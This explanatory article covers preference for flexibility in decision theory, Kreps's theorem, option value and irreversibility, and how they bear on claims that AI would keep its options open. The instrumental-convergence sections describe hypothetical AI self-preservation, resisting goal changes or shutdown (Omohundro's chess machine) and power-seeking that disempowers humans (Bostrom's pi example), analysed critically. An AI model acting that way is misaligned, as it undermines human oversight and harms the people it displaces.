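# Preference for flexibility in decision theory and option-seeking in AI

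## What is a preference for flexibility, and what is claimed about AI?

In economics and decision theory, an agent has a preference for flexibility if it ranks every set of options at least as high as each smaller set inside it. The idea applies to choices made in two stages, such as booking a restaurant on Monday, which determines the available dishes, and ordering a meal there on Friday. Since the late 1970s, economists have usually inferred that a person who makes an effort to get a longer menu does not yet know what she will want. Some writers on artificial intelligence similarly claim that an AI system that is unsure of its own values, or has several, would for that reason alone try to keep its options open.

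### Choosing a menu, then a meal

In this theory, a menu is any set of options from which someone will later choose one. Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Preference for Commitment*, compares a restaurant that has fish and burgers with one that has burgers and salad. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, point out that people also choose menus when they decide how much to save, which determines what they can afford later, or choose a career, which may determine where they can live.

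A taste is one possible ranking of the options. A utility function represents a taste by giving higher numbers to the options the agent ranks higher. If the agent knows exactly what it will get, only the order of the numbers matters. If the outcome is uncertain, the sizes of the numbers matter too, because in the standard model a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

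An agent that already knows its taste has an easy time with menus. If u is its utility function, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = the largest u(x) among the items x in A.

A person who knows her own preferences values a menu only by its best item. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique give the example of a photographer who wants one particular Canon camera and regards all shops that stock it as equivalent, whatever else they sell. Their character Alice knows that she ranks x above y and y above z, so she is indifferent between a menu of x alone, a menu of x and y, and a menu of all three.

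Alice has a preference for flexibility as economists define it, because a longer menu is never worse for her, though she gains nothing from the extra items. The interesting agents strictly prefer the longer menu. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered agents for whom two menus together may be strictly better than either one alone. For Alice, the combined menu is exactly as good as the better of the two. Kreps proved that, under suitable conditions, choices of this more general kind look as if they came from a person uncertain about their future tastes.

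For example, suppose that on Monday a diner thinks she is equally likely to be hungry or not very hungry at dinner. If she is hungry, she would get a utility of 10 from steak and 4 from salad. If she is not very hungry, she would get 2 from steak and 8 from salad.

| Where she books | Hungry evening | Light evening | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Salad only | 4 | 8 | 6 |
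| Steak and salad | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The restaurant with both dishes is worth 3 more than either of the others because she can order what suits her mood each evening. This depends on her learning her mood before she orders. If she had to phone in her order on Monday, she would be just as uncertain about her mood, but a menu with both dishes would be worth 6, the same as steak or salad alone. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) includes this condition in its definition of flexibility as the ability to achieve greater value when "missing but knowable information" comes to light later.

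The missing information can be about the world rather than oneself. In *Decision Flexibility*, a buyer chooses a Jeep over a Cadillac because he expects to drive on bad mountain roads, and a buyer unsure about the roads would have a similar reason. The calculation is the same whether the buyer is unsure about the roads or about his own future mood. So an AI system that keeps its options open may be certain of its goal and unsure only of the facts.

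### Uncertain, changing and plural values

People say they are "torn" or "don't know what they want" in at least three different situations, and a longer menu has a different effect in each.

The diner has uncertain values. She doesn't know which taste she will have on Friday, she expects to find out, and on Monday she already thinks it would be good to satisfy whichever taste she turns out to have. We can call this last attitude endorsement. Without it, she would have no reason to count the 8 she gets on a light evening as a gain, and the table would make no sense.

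A man on a diet wants on Monday to eat lightly on Friday, but he knows that once he sits down he will want fries. He has changing values. He may have no uncertainty about what he will want, and on Monday he doesn't endorse that taste, which he regards as a nuisance, so he may well book a restaurant that doesn't serve fries.

Some people approve of a coming change in their values. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of someone who decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. He also distinguishes a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about their values. People want to keep learning what they care about, which is like the diner's case. But an agent that is sure of its final goals usually has a reason to stop anyone from altering them, since it is more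 likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) applies the dieter's problem to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability or more. A system that expects to weigh future rewards differently later might try to constrain its future self by removing options.

Having plural values is different from being unsure of one's tastes. Suppose a woman has an offer of a good job abroad and a father at home who needs her. She cares about both and has no rate at which she would trade one against the other. She knows what she values, and waiting won't make the job or her father stop mattering. The longer menu was worth 3 to the diner because the diner's tastes would be settled by Friday, and she can't count on anything like that. She may still have a reason to keep both options open, but it has to be a different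 one.

An agent with several goals can be mistaken for one with plural values. The *AI Goals Forecast* by AI 2027, a project that forecasts AI development, describes two ways an AI might combine several goals, and neither puts it in the position of the woman with the job offer. In a weighted compromise, the AI weighs its goals against each other in all circumstances. If the weights are fixed, it has a rate of exchange between goals and therefore a single utility function, like Alice, though its tastes are more complicated. In an "if-else" compromise, the AI cares about different things in different circumstances. If it can't foresee which circumstance will arise and is content for the matching goal to take over, it closely resembles the diner.

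The AI literature doesn't always distinguish these situations. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which is about AI systems that serve a human user, recommends that a system preserve the person's future options when its estimates of their preferences are "uncertain, internally conflicted, or unstable". This single recommendation for all three conditions suits the diner but is doubtful for the dieter, at least if preserving options means leaving the fries on the menu. However, the paper uses the idea more broadly, to cover a person's capacity to shape their own future, and on that reading the dieter's freedom to rule out fries might itself be an option worth protecting.

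### Instrumental convergence

AI risk researchers came to the idea of keeping options open by a separate route. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. If being off means playing no chess, it should try to keep anyone from turning it off. Bostrom named the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact,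 cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Keeping one's options open is not one of the five, but Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists it among the aims that others have since proposed, and suggests that many if not all of them are forms of seeking power.

### The inference from uncertain or plural values

In arguments of this kind, the observer is uncertain about the agent's preferences, but the agent is not. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes Bostrom as advising humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. Tarsney makes the agent's certainty explicit. He represents our ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random, then assumes that the agent is certain its utilities will not change. His agents are like Alice, except that we don't know their rankings.

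In the inference at issue here, the agent itself is uncertain about its goals. In one version, from the Effective Altruism Forum post *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, an AI that is good at philosophy should, it seems, be morally uncertain itself and work at "option value maximization" for itself instead of simply doing what humans want. Moral uncertainty is only one way of lacking a settled goal, and the general claim is broader. It holds that uncertain or plural values by themselves produce option-seeking, which means acting to keep or gain later options, whatever the agent finally wants and with no single objective behind it.

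If the general claim were right, a system with no settled goal would seek options because its goal was unsettled. This would undercut the hope that such a system falls outside the instrumental convergence argument, which needs a final goal for the options to serve.

The inference has roughly these steps:

1. The agent expects to have one of several tastes later, or has several values now.
2. A longer menu is therefore worth more to it than a shorter one.
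3. It therefore acts to keep its menu long, or to lengthen it.

When values are uncertain, the second step follows from the first by the arithmetic in the diner's table, without any theorem. The same conditions apply: the diner must learn her taste in time, and she must endorse the taste she ends up with. Kreps's theorem starts from observed choices and describes them as if they came from uncertain tastes, without showing that they did. The table doesn't apply to plural values, because there are no probabilities to put in it and no equivalent of Friday, when the diner learns her taste.

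The phrase "whatever the agent finally wants" is also too strong. An extra dish is worth something to the diner only if, in some mood she might be in, she would like it better than everything already on the menu. If soup were her favorite in every mood, a restaurant that served only soup would be enough for her, however unsure she was about the rest of her ranking. So an uncertain agent has reason to want only the options that would rank first under some taste it thinks possible. Whether those include money, computing power or staying switched on depends on which tastes it thinks possible.

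### Three strengths of option-seeking

The third step, from valuing options to acting to get them, covers very different behaviours. An agent might accept options when doing so requires no sacrifice, give up something else to get them, or take them in ways that leave others worse off. For any argument about option-seeking AI, we should ask which of these behaviours it supports.

The diner who lets the waiter leave the dessert card on the table accepts a free option. Hardly anything follows from this, because Alice, who is indifferent, can also keep the card or equally well send it back. Gallow, in a passage that Tarsney quotes, complains that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, the claim that power is useful becomes easy to establish and therefore uninteresting. Most real options are not free, since, as Tarsney concedes, most if not all choices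 close off some possibilities while leaving others open.

The diner would drive across town for the restaurant with both dishes if she lost less than 3 by making the drive. Her option value is the most she would give up to keep the extra dish on the menu, and it shrinks as she becomes surer of her mood. An agent with a fixed goal may also give something up for more options. Tarsney considers an agent that can take a small risk of a bad outcome for the chance of a more powerful position, where power means the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it can bring about. If the more powerful position only adds some lotteries, whether the agent takes the risk depends on its goal. If the position widens the range in every direction, as more money might, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will take the risk when it is small enough. These agents know what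 they want, so their willingness to take the risk doesn't come from uncertainty about their values.

People worry that AI will take options at others' expense. The diner does this in a small way if she books tables at two restaurants on a busy night and cancels one at the last minute, so that another party eats at home. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence that wanted only to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats to itself, and humans could be both resource and threat. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and argues that none establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity.

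Taking options from other people differs in kind from giving something up to keep one's own. A person who wouldn't drive across town for a second dish might still hold a second restaurant table, if holding it is no trouble to her and she doesn't mind about the other party. Her choice hardly depends on how strongly she wants options. It depends on whether the options are scarce and how much she cares about the people who lose them, and the theory of menus covers neither because it models only one person. Tarsney also leaves open whether seeking power means disempowering others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking for it, so that everyone has complete power over the pizza at once. Where people want different things and won't defer to each other, he thinks it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous, and that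 an agent seeking it will to some extent try to disempower the rest. Being unsure of one's own taste creates neither the scarcity nor the indifference to others, so a considerate diner who can't decide will still cancel the second table early enough for someone else to have it.

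## What does Kreps's theorem prove?

The diner used two moods and their probabilities to rank restaurants by their menus. An economist who watches someone book restaurants sees only the ranking. Kreps worked out exactly which rankings of menus could have come from a calculation like the diner's, for any finite set of options.

### Two conditions and a formula

Suppose an agent ranks all the menus that can be made from a finite set of options. The ranking is complete, so for any two menus the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is also transitive, so if menu A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Kreps added two conditions.

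1. Monotonicity: a menu is at least as good as every smaller menu inside it. This is the preference for flexibility itself.
2. Ordinal submodularity (submodularity for short): if adding B to A makes A no better, then adding B to any larger menu that contains A makes that menu no better either.

Kreps proved that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies both conditions if and only if there are a finite list of states s and a utility U(x, s) for each option x in each state, such that the agent ranks menus by

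V(A) = the sum, over all states s, of the largest U(x, s) among the items x in A.

Each state represents one possible later taste. The formula has no separate term for probabilities because U can include them. In Kreps's example, a diner will like steak best with probability 0.9 and chicken best with probability 0.1. If the right dish is worth 1 to her and the wrong one nothing, U is 0.9 for steak in the first state and 0.1 for chicken in the second. The steak restaurant therefore scores 0.9, the chicken restaurant 0.1, and a restaurant with both dishes 1. Alice's case has only one state because she knows her ranking.

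Submodularity, the harder condition to picture, excludes options that become useful only when certain others are available. For example, a diner might be in the mood for steak, chicken or fish, and judge a restaurant by how she would fare in whichever mood it serves worst. Adding chicken to a steak restaurant does nothing for her, since she would still be stuck if she wanted fish. Adding chicken to a restaurant that already has steak and fish improves her worst case. Her ranking satisfies monotonicity but violates submodularity. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, mention this way of judging menus as a potentially interesting model that Kreps's requirements exclude. The example is also a reason for caution about inferring option-seeking from uncertainty about tastes, since this diner is unsure of hers and yet wouldn't walk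 an extra block to add chicken to steak unless fish came with it.

### Why the theorem holds

One direction is easy. If A contains B, then in every state the best item in A is at least as good as the best item in B, so A's sum is at least as large. Submodularity also follows. If adding B to A leaves the sum unchanged, then no term rose, since no term can fall. So in every state A already has something as good as anything in B, and adding B cannot improve any menu that contains A.

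The other direction is harder because we have only the ranking and must construct the tastes. Say that A dominates B if adding B to A makes it no better. If A dominates both B and C, it also dominates the two together. This is because B adds nothing to A, so by submodularity it adds nothing to A combined with C, which is itself no better than A. The union of everything A dominates is therefore the largest set A dominates. Call it f(A). It includes A, and the agent is indifferent between A and f(A).

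Bob, the counterpart of Alice in the paper by Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique, is a convenient test case. He may turn out to have Alice's ranking, x above y above z, or he may rank y above x above z. Suppose he is indifferent today between a menu of x alone and a menu of y alone. Neither x nor y dominates the other, but both dominate z, which he will never like best if he has anything else. The largest dominated sets are:

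- {z} for the menu z
- {x, z} for the menu x
- {y, z} for the menu y
- all three options for the menu with x and y

We now create one state for each of these sets. In the state for a set F, every option outside F is equally good and every option inside F is worthless. A menu has some value in that state unless all its options are in F. For Bob, the states are a taste satisfied by either x or y, a taste for y only, and a taste for x only. In the state for the full set, every option is worthless, so we can drop that state.

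We still have to choose a weight for each state. A menu loses the weight of every state whose set contains the whole menu. Any dominated set strictly larger than f(A) ranks strictly above it, so if we assign weights from the top of the ranking down, the larger sets already have theirs when we reach f(A). We then give f(A) the positive weight that brings the menu's total loss to the figure required by its place in the ranking, choosing a bigger figure at each step down. With finitely many menus the process ends, and the sum reproduces the ranking. In Bob's case, we can give each of the three states a weight of 1. The menu z then scores 0, x and y score 2 each, and x and y together score 3.

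We can also tell from the dominated sets whether a single later taste could explain someone's choices. Alice's sets are {z}, {y, z} and {x, y, z}, each contained in the next. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique show that a single ranking of the options generates a system of dominated sets exactly when the sets nest like this. Bob's sets {x, z} and {y, z} don't nest, so explaining his choices by later tastes takes at least two.

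### Liking options is the assumption

The construction gave Bob three tastes, none of which matches either of his two real ones. Both real tastes rank x and y above z, with no tie between x and y, whereas all three invented tastes contain ties. The invented tastes still reproduce how he ranks menus, which is all the theorem requires.

In the difficult half of the theorem, Kreps assumes that larger menus are never worse and derives uncertainty about future tastes as a way to describe the resulting preferences. Suppose a man enjoys reading long menus but always orders the same soup. If he ranks restaurants by the number of dishes they offer, his ranking satisfies both conditions, so Kreps's formula fits him, even though it lists future tastes he will never have. Kreps claims only that his representation "rationalizes" such choices. His paper is descriptive, and in it he does not advise people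 to keep their options open or identify what is going on in their heads.

The argument about AI goes in the opposite direction, from uncertain tastes to the value of a longer menu. Anyone who cites Kreps for the claim that an uncertain AI would want options needs only the easy half of the theorem, which compares the best item on each menu state by state. The difficult half would let us infer from an AI's habit of keeping options open that it can be described as having uncertain tastes, but the soup eater shows how little such a description can mean. Needing only the easy half doesn't make the claim less true, but the claim still depends on its premises, including the expected-utility arithmetic that the worst-case diner rejects.

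The numbers in the formula also don't measure anything by themselves. The steak-and-chicken diner ranks a menu with both dishes above steak alone, and steak alone above chicken alone. A probability of 0.6 for a steak evening and 0.4 for a chicken evening gives the same ranking as 0.9 and 0.1. Equal probabilities also give that ranking if steak on a steak evening is worth 3 and chicken on a chicken evening is worth 2. Kreps acknowledges that neither the states nor their probabilities are unique. His second theorem describes which changes to the list of states leave the ranking intact, though Dekel and colleagues see no simple or useful way to state the full set of such changes.

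An agent's ranking of menus can have an additive representation even if she doesn't simply add her utilities across states. Dekel and colleagues give the example of an agent who multiplies her utilities in two states and adds the utility in a third. No rescaling could turn this into a plain sum over the same tastes, but her ranking of menus still has an additive representation with different tastes. An observer who saw only her choices among menus could not tell that she had multiplied utilities.

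They contrast this with Leonard Savage's 1954 result, which derives an agent's subjective probabilities from its preferences among bets. Much of the result's appeal is that these probabilities are unique. Without uniqueness, it is hard to read the states as the agent's own view of what may happen.

### A fixed goal in an uncertain world

A driver wants only to reach a cabin before dark. With probability 0.9 the road will be dry and only the fast car will make it in time. With probability 0.1 it will be deep in snow and only the Jeep will get through. Her probability of arriving in time is 0.9 if her garage holds only the car, 0.1 if it holds only the Jeep, and 1 if it holds both. These numbers are the same as the steak-and-chicken diner's, but the driver has no doubt about her values.

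In general, let o(x, s) be the outcome of taking option x when the world is in state s, p(s) the probability of s, and u a fixed utility function over outcomes. The agent ranks menus by the sum over s of p(s) times the largest u(o(x, s)) among the options x in the menu. Defining U(x, s) as p(s) times u(o(x, s)) gives Kreps's formula.

The translation also works in reverse. Any agent with uncertain tastes can be described as having fixed ones. If steak on an evening when the diner wants steak and steak on an evening when she wants chicken count as different outcomes, she has one fixed utility function over outcomes and is uncertain only about what kind of evening it will be. A mood does differ from snow on the road, since someone could try to talk her into another mood, but the difference doesn't affect how she ranks menus. Someone who sees an AI system keep its options open therefore can't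 conclude from that alone that its values are uncertain.

Dekel and colleagues were mostly interested in another reading, which Kreps proposed in 1992. The agent may know that her list of what could happen is incomplete. She sees that one factor matters and suspects there are others she can't name. She can still think about how well or badly things might go for her, so her states are possible payoffs that stand in for events she can't describe. Dekel and colleagues "remain agnostic" about whether she really foresees these payoffs or only chooses as if she did. A person who keeps some savings in cash "just in case", with no particular case in mind, fits this reading better than the one the diner illustrates.

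### One ranking of menus

Some versions of the AI argument claim that an agent with uncertain values seeks options independently of any single objective. In one sense this is right. Bob has no settled wish for y, and no single taste explains why he keeps it on his menu. Even if we learned that he would end up with Alice's ranking, that ranking alone wouldn't explain why he refused today to give up y.

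But Bob still has a single objective, V. The theorem assumes one complete and transitive ranking of menus, and Bob always chooses the highest-ranked menu. Completeness is a demanding assumption, because he must be able to compare every menu that is excellent for one of his possible tastes with every menu that is excellent for the other. The formula makes these comparisons by adding utilities across tastes, which amounts to setting a rate of exchange between them. The diner who gets 10 from steak when hungry and 8 from salad when not has already decided how much her light evenings matter relative to her hungry ones, though she doesn't know which kind of evening it will be.

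This means that an agent with the kind of uncertainty that Kreps modelled is still subject to the instrumental convergence argument. An agent like Bob has a final goal in the sense that the argument requires, but the goal is defined over menus, or over pairs of an option and a taste. An agent that could not compare a gain under one value with a loss under another would fail the theorem's first assumption, whether or not it satisfied monotonicity.

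### Which tastes does the agent expect?

Koopmans (1962) tried to formalize the idea well before 1979, in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*. He came to it from the theory of economic growth, in which a planner usually has to rank consumption over many decades as if tastes were known from the start. His alternative, as he later described it in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, was to express a present preference for keeping future preferences flexible, between different goods at one time or the same goods at different times. Such a planner might build machinery that can make many products, even if cheaper machinery would suit any one production plan better.

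Most work since Kreps has tried to recover more from an agent's choices than he could, usually by letting the agent choose among richer things than plain menus and restricting the tastes an observer may attribute to it. Klaus Nehring did both in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (1999). His agents compare plans that assign a menu to each event, such as a long menu if it rains and a short one if it doesn't. He allowed only tastes that sort the options into two classes, such as satisfactory and unsatisfactory dishes. Dekel and colleagues report that only one set of such tastes then fits a given agent's choices, though it is typically larger than necessary.

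Their own method was to put lotteries on the menus. They illustrate the problem and their solution with an agent who prefers longer menus to shorter ones. In a version that uses dishes instead of their abstract options, two different lists of three tastes explain her ranking equally well.

| Dish | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 4 | Taste 5 | Taste 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
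| Chicken | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If she expects tastes 1 to 3, any single dish scores 4, any pair 5, and the full menu 6. If she expects tastes 4 to 6, the scores are 3, 5 and 6. The menus rank in the same order in both cases, even though the two sets of tastes don't overlap.

Now suppose she has a menu with two items, steak or a coin toss between chicken and fish, and is asked whether she would like to add a coin toss between steak and chicken. Under tastes 1 to 3, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition, because in each of these tastes something already on the menu is at least as good. Under tastes 4 to 6, the addition raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, entirely because of taste 5, in which the new coin toss is worth 1.5 and both original items are worth 1. Her answer therefore rules out at least one of the lists.

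Dekel and colleagues turned this into a general result. They assume that each later taste obeys expected utility, that the agent doesn't care whether she may also randomize among the items on her menu, and that some technical conditions hold. Her ranking of menus of lotteries then determines the set of later tastes she considers possible. To see why, picture the lotteries over three dishes as points in a triangle. An expected-utility taste divides the triangle with straight, parallel lines, and the lotteries on one line are equally good under that taste. To test whether the agent considers a particular taste possible, we can build a menu with one edge along one of that taste's lines and the other edges along lines of the other tastes, then extend the menu slightly beyond the first edge. The extension adds a better option only under the taste being tested, so an agent who cares about the extension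 must consider that taste possible.

Because the set of tastes is unique, Dekel and colleagues propose its size as a measure of uncertainty about the future. If one agent cares about an addition to a menu whenever another does, the first agent's set of tastes includes all of the second's. The expected-utility set is also the smallest that could explain the ranking if two further conditions hold: larger menus are never worse, and an addition that improves a menu still improves it after both versions are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third menu. This comparison covers only explanations in which doing better under any one taste always makes a menu better. Dekel, Lipman, Rustichini and Todd Sarver later found that two of the 2001 results on which rankings have such representations needed stronger axioms, which they supplied in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State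 Space: A Corrigendum*. The uniqueness result rests on a third, more general representation.

These gains require choices among lotteries. For ordinary menus, Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, showed that an additive formula exists even without Kreps's two conditions, if some tastes may count negatively, as the dieter's craving for fries does when he books on Monday. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique bound the number of states this takes, and with three options 14 always suffice. The result covers every complete and transitive ranking of menus, even an alphabetical one, so the existence of such a formula shows only that the agent's ranking is complete and transitive. Kreps's conditions, monotonicity and submodularity, let us write the sum with every taste counting positively.

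### Watching what the agent orders

Even in the lottery framework, choices among menus don't reveal the agent's probabilities. If an observer halves the probability of a taste and doubles all of its utilities, the sum doesn't change, so the observer can't tell whether the taste matters because it is likely or because the stakes are high when it occurs. An outside standard of comparison can help. Dekel and colleagues suggest money, if the agent values it equally in every mood. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) uses objective events that change the probabilities of the tastes but not the tastes themselves. Suppose the diner is more likely to want steak in cold weather. If we misjudged how much steak evenings matter to her, we would have to correct her probabilities by the same factor in cold weather and in warm, and they could no longer add up to 1 in both.

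Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, used more direct information, the agent's eventual choices from the menu. Suppose we infer from the steak-and-chicken diner's choices among menus of lotteries that her steak mood has weight 0.9 and her chicken mood 0.1. She may want steak nine times in ten, with the choice of dish mattering equally every evening, or the moods may be equally likely, with the choice mattering nine times as much on steak evenings. If both dishes are on the menu over many evenings and she orders chicken half the time, the second explanation is right.

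This works only if she predicts her own choices correctly, which Ahn and Sarver express as two conditions. If she strictly prefers a menu with a dish added, she must sometimes order that dish. Conversely, if she sometimes orders the dish, and not just to break a tie, she must strictly prefer the menu that includes it. They check for ties by changing the lotteries slightly, since a strict preference survives a small enough change and a tie may not. When both conditions hold, a single list of tastes, with one set of probabilities and utilities (up to a common change of scale), explains both her bookings and her orders.

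Each condition can fail on its own. If a diner never cared whether a restaurant had fish but regularly orders it, she has a taste she didn't foresee. In the model of this failure, she may still be right about the relative chances of the tastes she did foresee. A diner who insists on having fish available but never orders it may value freedom of choice for its own sake, as Ahn and Sarver suggest. The soup eater with the long menus is an extreme case of this second failure. His bookings satisfy both of Kreps's conditions, but his orders show that he doesn't have the uncertain tastes in the formula.

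The same comparison could in principle show whether an AI system that collects options has any use for them, but it would take a long record. Someone who never uses a fire exit may still be prudent to have one, and an option needed once in a thousand days can go unused for years. Ahn and Sarver add that an agent should learn about an unforeseen taste the first time it appears, so its ranking of menus may change while we are still collecting observations. Later choices alone also don't show whether an agent's choices vary with its mood or with the facts. The driver with the fixed goal takes the Jeep on one trip in ten, just as the diner orders chicken on one evening in ten, and to tell the two cases apart an observer has to know the road conditions as well as which car the driver took.

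## How much is an extra option worth?

Kreps's diner, who will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, values a steak restaurant at 0.9 and a restaurant with both dishes at 1. The option of chicken is therefore worth 0.1 to her, provided that whatever she gives up for it is worth the same to her in every mood.

We can do the same subtraction for any menu. Let p(s) be the probability of taste s, and u(x, s) the utility of option x under that taste. Adding x to a menu A is worth

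the sum, over the tastes s that rank x above everything in A, of p(s) × (u(x, s) − the largest u(a, s) among the items a in A).

Under all other tastes, the agent chooses what she would have chosen without x. Suppose the kitchen offers to add an omelette that is worth 0.5 to the diner in either mood. If the menu already has steak and chicken, adding the omelette gains her nothing, because she never likes it best. If the menu has only steak, adding it gains her 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, because on a chicken evening she would rather have an omelette than steak. In general, a dish adds at most as much to a menu as to a smaller menu contained in it, because under each taste the best dish on the larger menu is at least as good as the best on the smaller one.

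Option value also depends on how unsure the agent is. If the diner will want steak with probability p, the better single dish is worth the larger of p and 1 − p, and adding the other dish is worth the smaller. So the second dish is worth 0.01 to someone who is 99 percent sure which dish she will want and 0.5 to someone who has no idea. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2010) extends this kind of comparison to agents who choose repeatedly, as people do when they save, and matches a greater preference for flexibility to an ordering of the agents' beliefs about their future tastes.

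### Finding out in time

The formula assumes that the agent knows her taste by the time she chooses. If the diner doesn't learn her mood before ordering, she should order steak at the restaurant with both dishes, so that restaurant is worth 0.9 to her, the same as the steak restaurant. If she learns her mood in time with probability q, the restaurant with both dishes is worth 0.9 + 0.1q.

| Menu | She never learns her mood | She learns it before ordering |
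|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Steak and chicken | 0.9 | 1 |

Neither the extra dish nor the knowledge is worth anything without the other, so there is no sensible way to divide the 0.1 between them.

A weak hint may also be worth nothing. Suppose a friend guesses the diner's mood and is right 80 percent of the time, whichever mood it is. When the friend guesses chicken, the probability that the diner wants chicken rises from 0.1 to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and she should still order steak. The guesses help only if the friend is right more than 90 percent of the time. At 95 percent, the menu with both dishes is worth 0.95.

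The longer menu also adds nothing if she already knows on Monday what she will want on Friday, because she can book a one-dish restaurant that serves it and get a payoff of 1 every time. A longer menu is valuable only if she is still uncertain when she chooses the restaurant and learns what she wants before she chooses the dish.

A plan that depends on outside events can sometimes replace a long menu. In *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Sadowski's paper on uncertain tastes, a retailer signs a contract with her supplier before she knows tomorrow's demand. The contract can't depend on demand, which only she will observe, but it can depend on a public index of consumer confidence. Because the index is an imperfect guide to demand, she values the option to choose the quantity later. If the index tracked demand perfectly, the contract could set the best quantity for each reading, and she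 would gain nothing from that option.

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024) sets out the argument in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each possible result, so her expected utility is a sum of maxima. If she doesn't look, she must pick one act for all the results, so her expected utility is the maximum of a sum, which is never larger. Looking is strictly better unless one act would be best whatever the observation showed, as steak was with the friend who is right 80 percent of the time.

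Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer a horse's probability of winning given everything she knows to its probability given only that the champion jockey is riding it, since each is correct for the evidence it uses. Others had found similar arguments earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931. Good's proof assumes an agent with one utility function and one set of probabilities, and the result can fail for an agent with several.

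In the theorem, the agent gains information while its menu stays fixed. The option-value formula instead adds items to the menu without changing what the agent knows. So an agent that is unsure of its tastes might give something up either to learn more about them or to have more options. If the diner can easily work out on Monday what she will want on Friday, she should do that rather than make the longer drive to the restaurant that serves both dishes.

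### Choices that cannot be undone

Environmental economists reached the same calculation by studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper from the same year, considered irreversible choices. A planner can preserve a tract of land or develop it, without knowing how much each will be worth. If she preserves it now, she can still develop it later, but she can't undo development.

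For example, suppose a planner can clear a forest for farming today or wait ten years to decide. Farming would earn 3 over those ten years and 14 afterwards. The forest earns nothing in the meantime, but by then biologists will know whether it is worth 30 or 2, which are equally likely today. If she has to make a final choice today, she clears the forest, because clearing it is worth 17 and keeping it is worth 16 on average. If she waits, she keeps the forest if it is worth 30 and clears it for 14 if it is worth 2, which averages 22.

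*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) returned to the model and defined the option value as the average value of the better later use, minus the value of whichever later use is better on average. Here that is 22 − 16 = 6. It is never negative, for the same reason that free information never hurts in Good's theorem. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, instead compares waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments, which gives 22 − 17 = 5. This figure is lower because it takes into account the 3 from farming that the planner gives up by waiting. If farming would earn more than 8 in the first ten years, she should clear the forest now, even though she might regret it.

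Fisher points out that postponing the decision has value only because the planner learns something in the meantime, and that this information has value only because she can still act on it. The OECD chapter adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

Arrow and Fisher called this quantity quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older "option value" in environmental economics, which comes from people's dislike of risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value matters just as much to a planner who is indifferent to risk as to anyone else. Fisher shows that its formula is equivalent to one that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. In their theory, a firm that can put off building a factory holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price.

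These results don't imply that uncertain agents should generally wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher's planner learns as time passes, whether or not she develops the land. But we often learn by acting. Someone who wonders whether she would enjoy living abroad won't find out by staying at home, so her uncertainty may be a reason to go, even if going closes off some options.

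It may also be unclear which choice keeps options open. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should postpone action on global warming until the science improves. By postponing, governments avoid spending money they can't recover, but they allow warming they can't reverse. An agent that wants to preserve its options then has to compare the options each choice would close.

The planner also had to develop all of the land or none of it, and the results are less clear-cut when she can choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the prospect of learning leads people to keep more flexibility in a wider range of cases than economists had recognized. But the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

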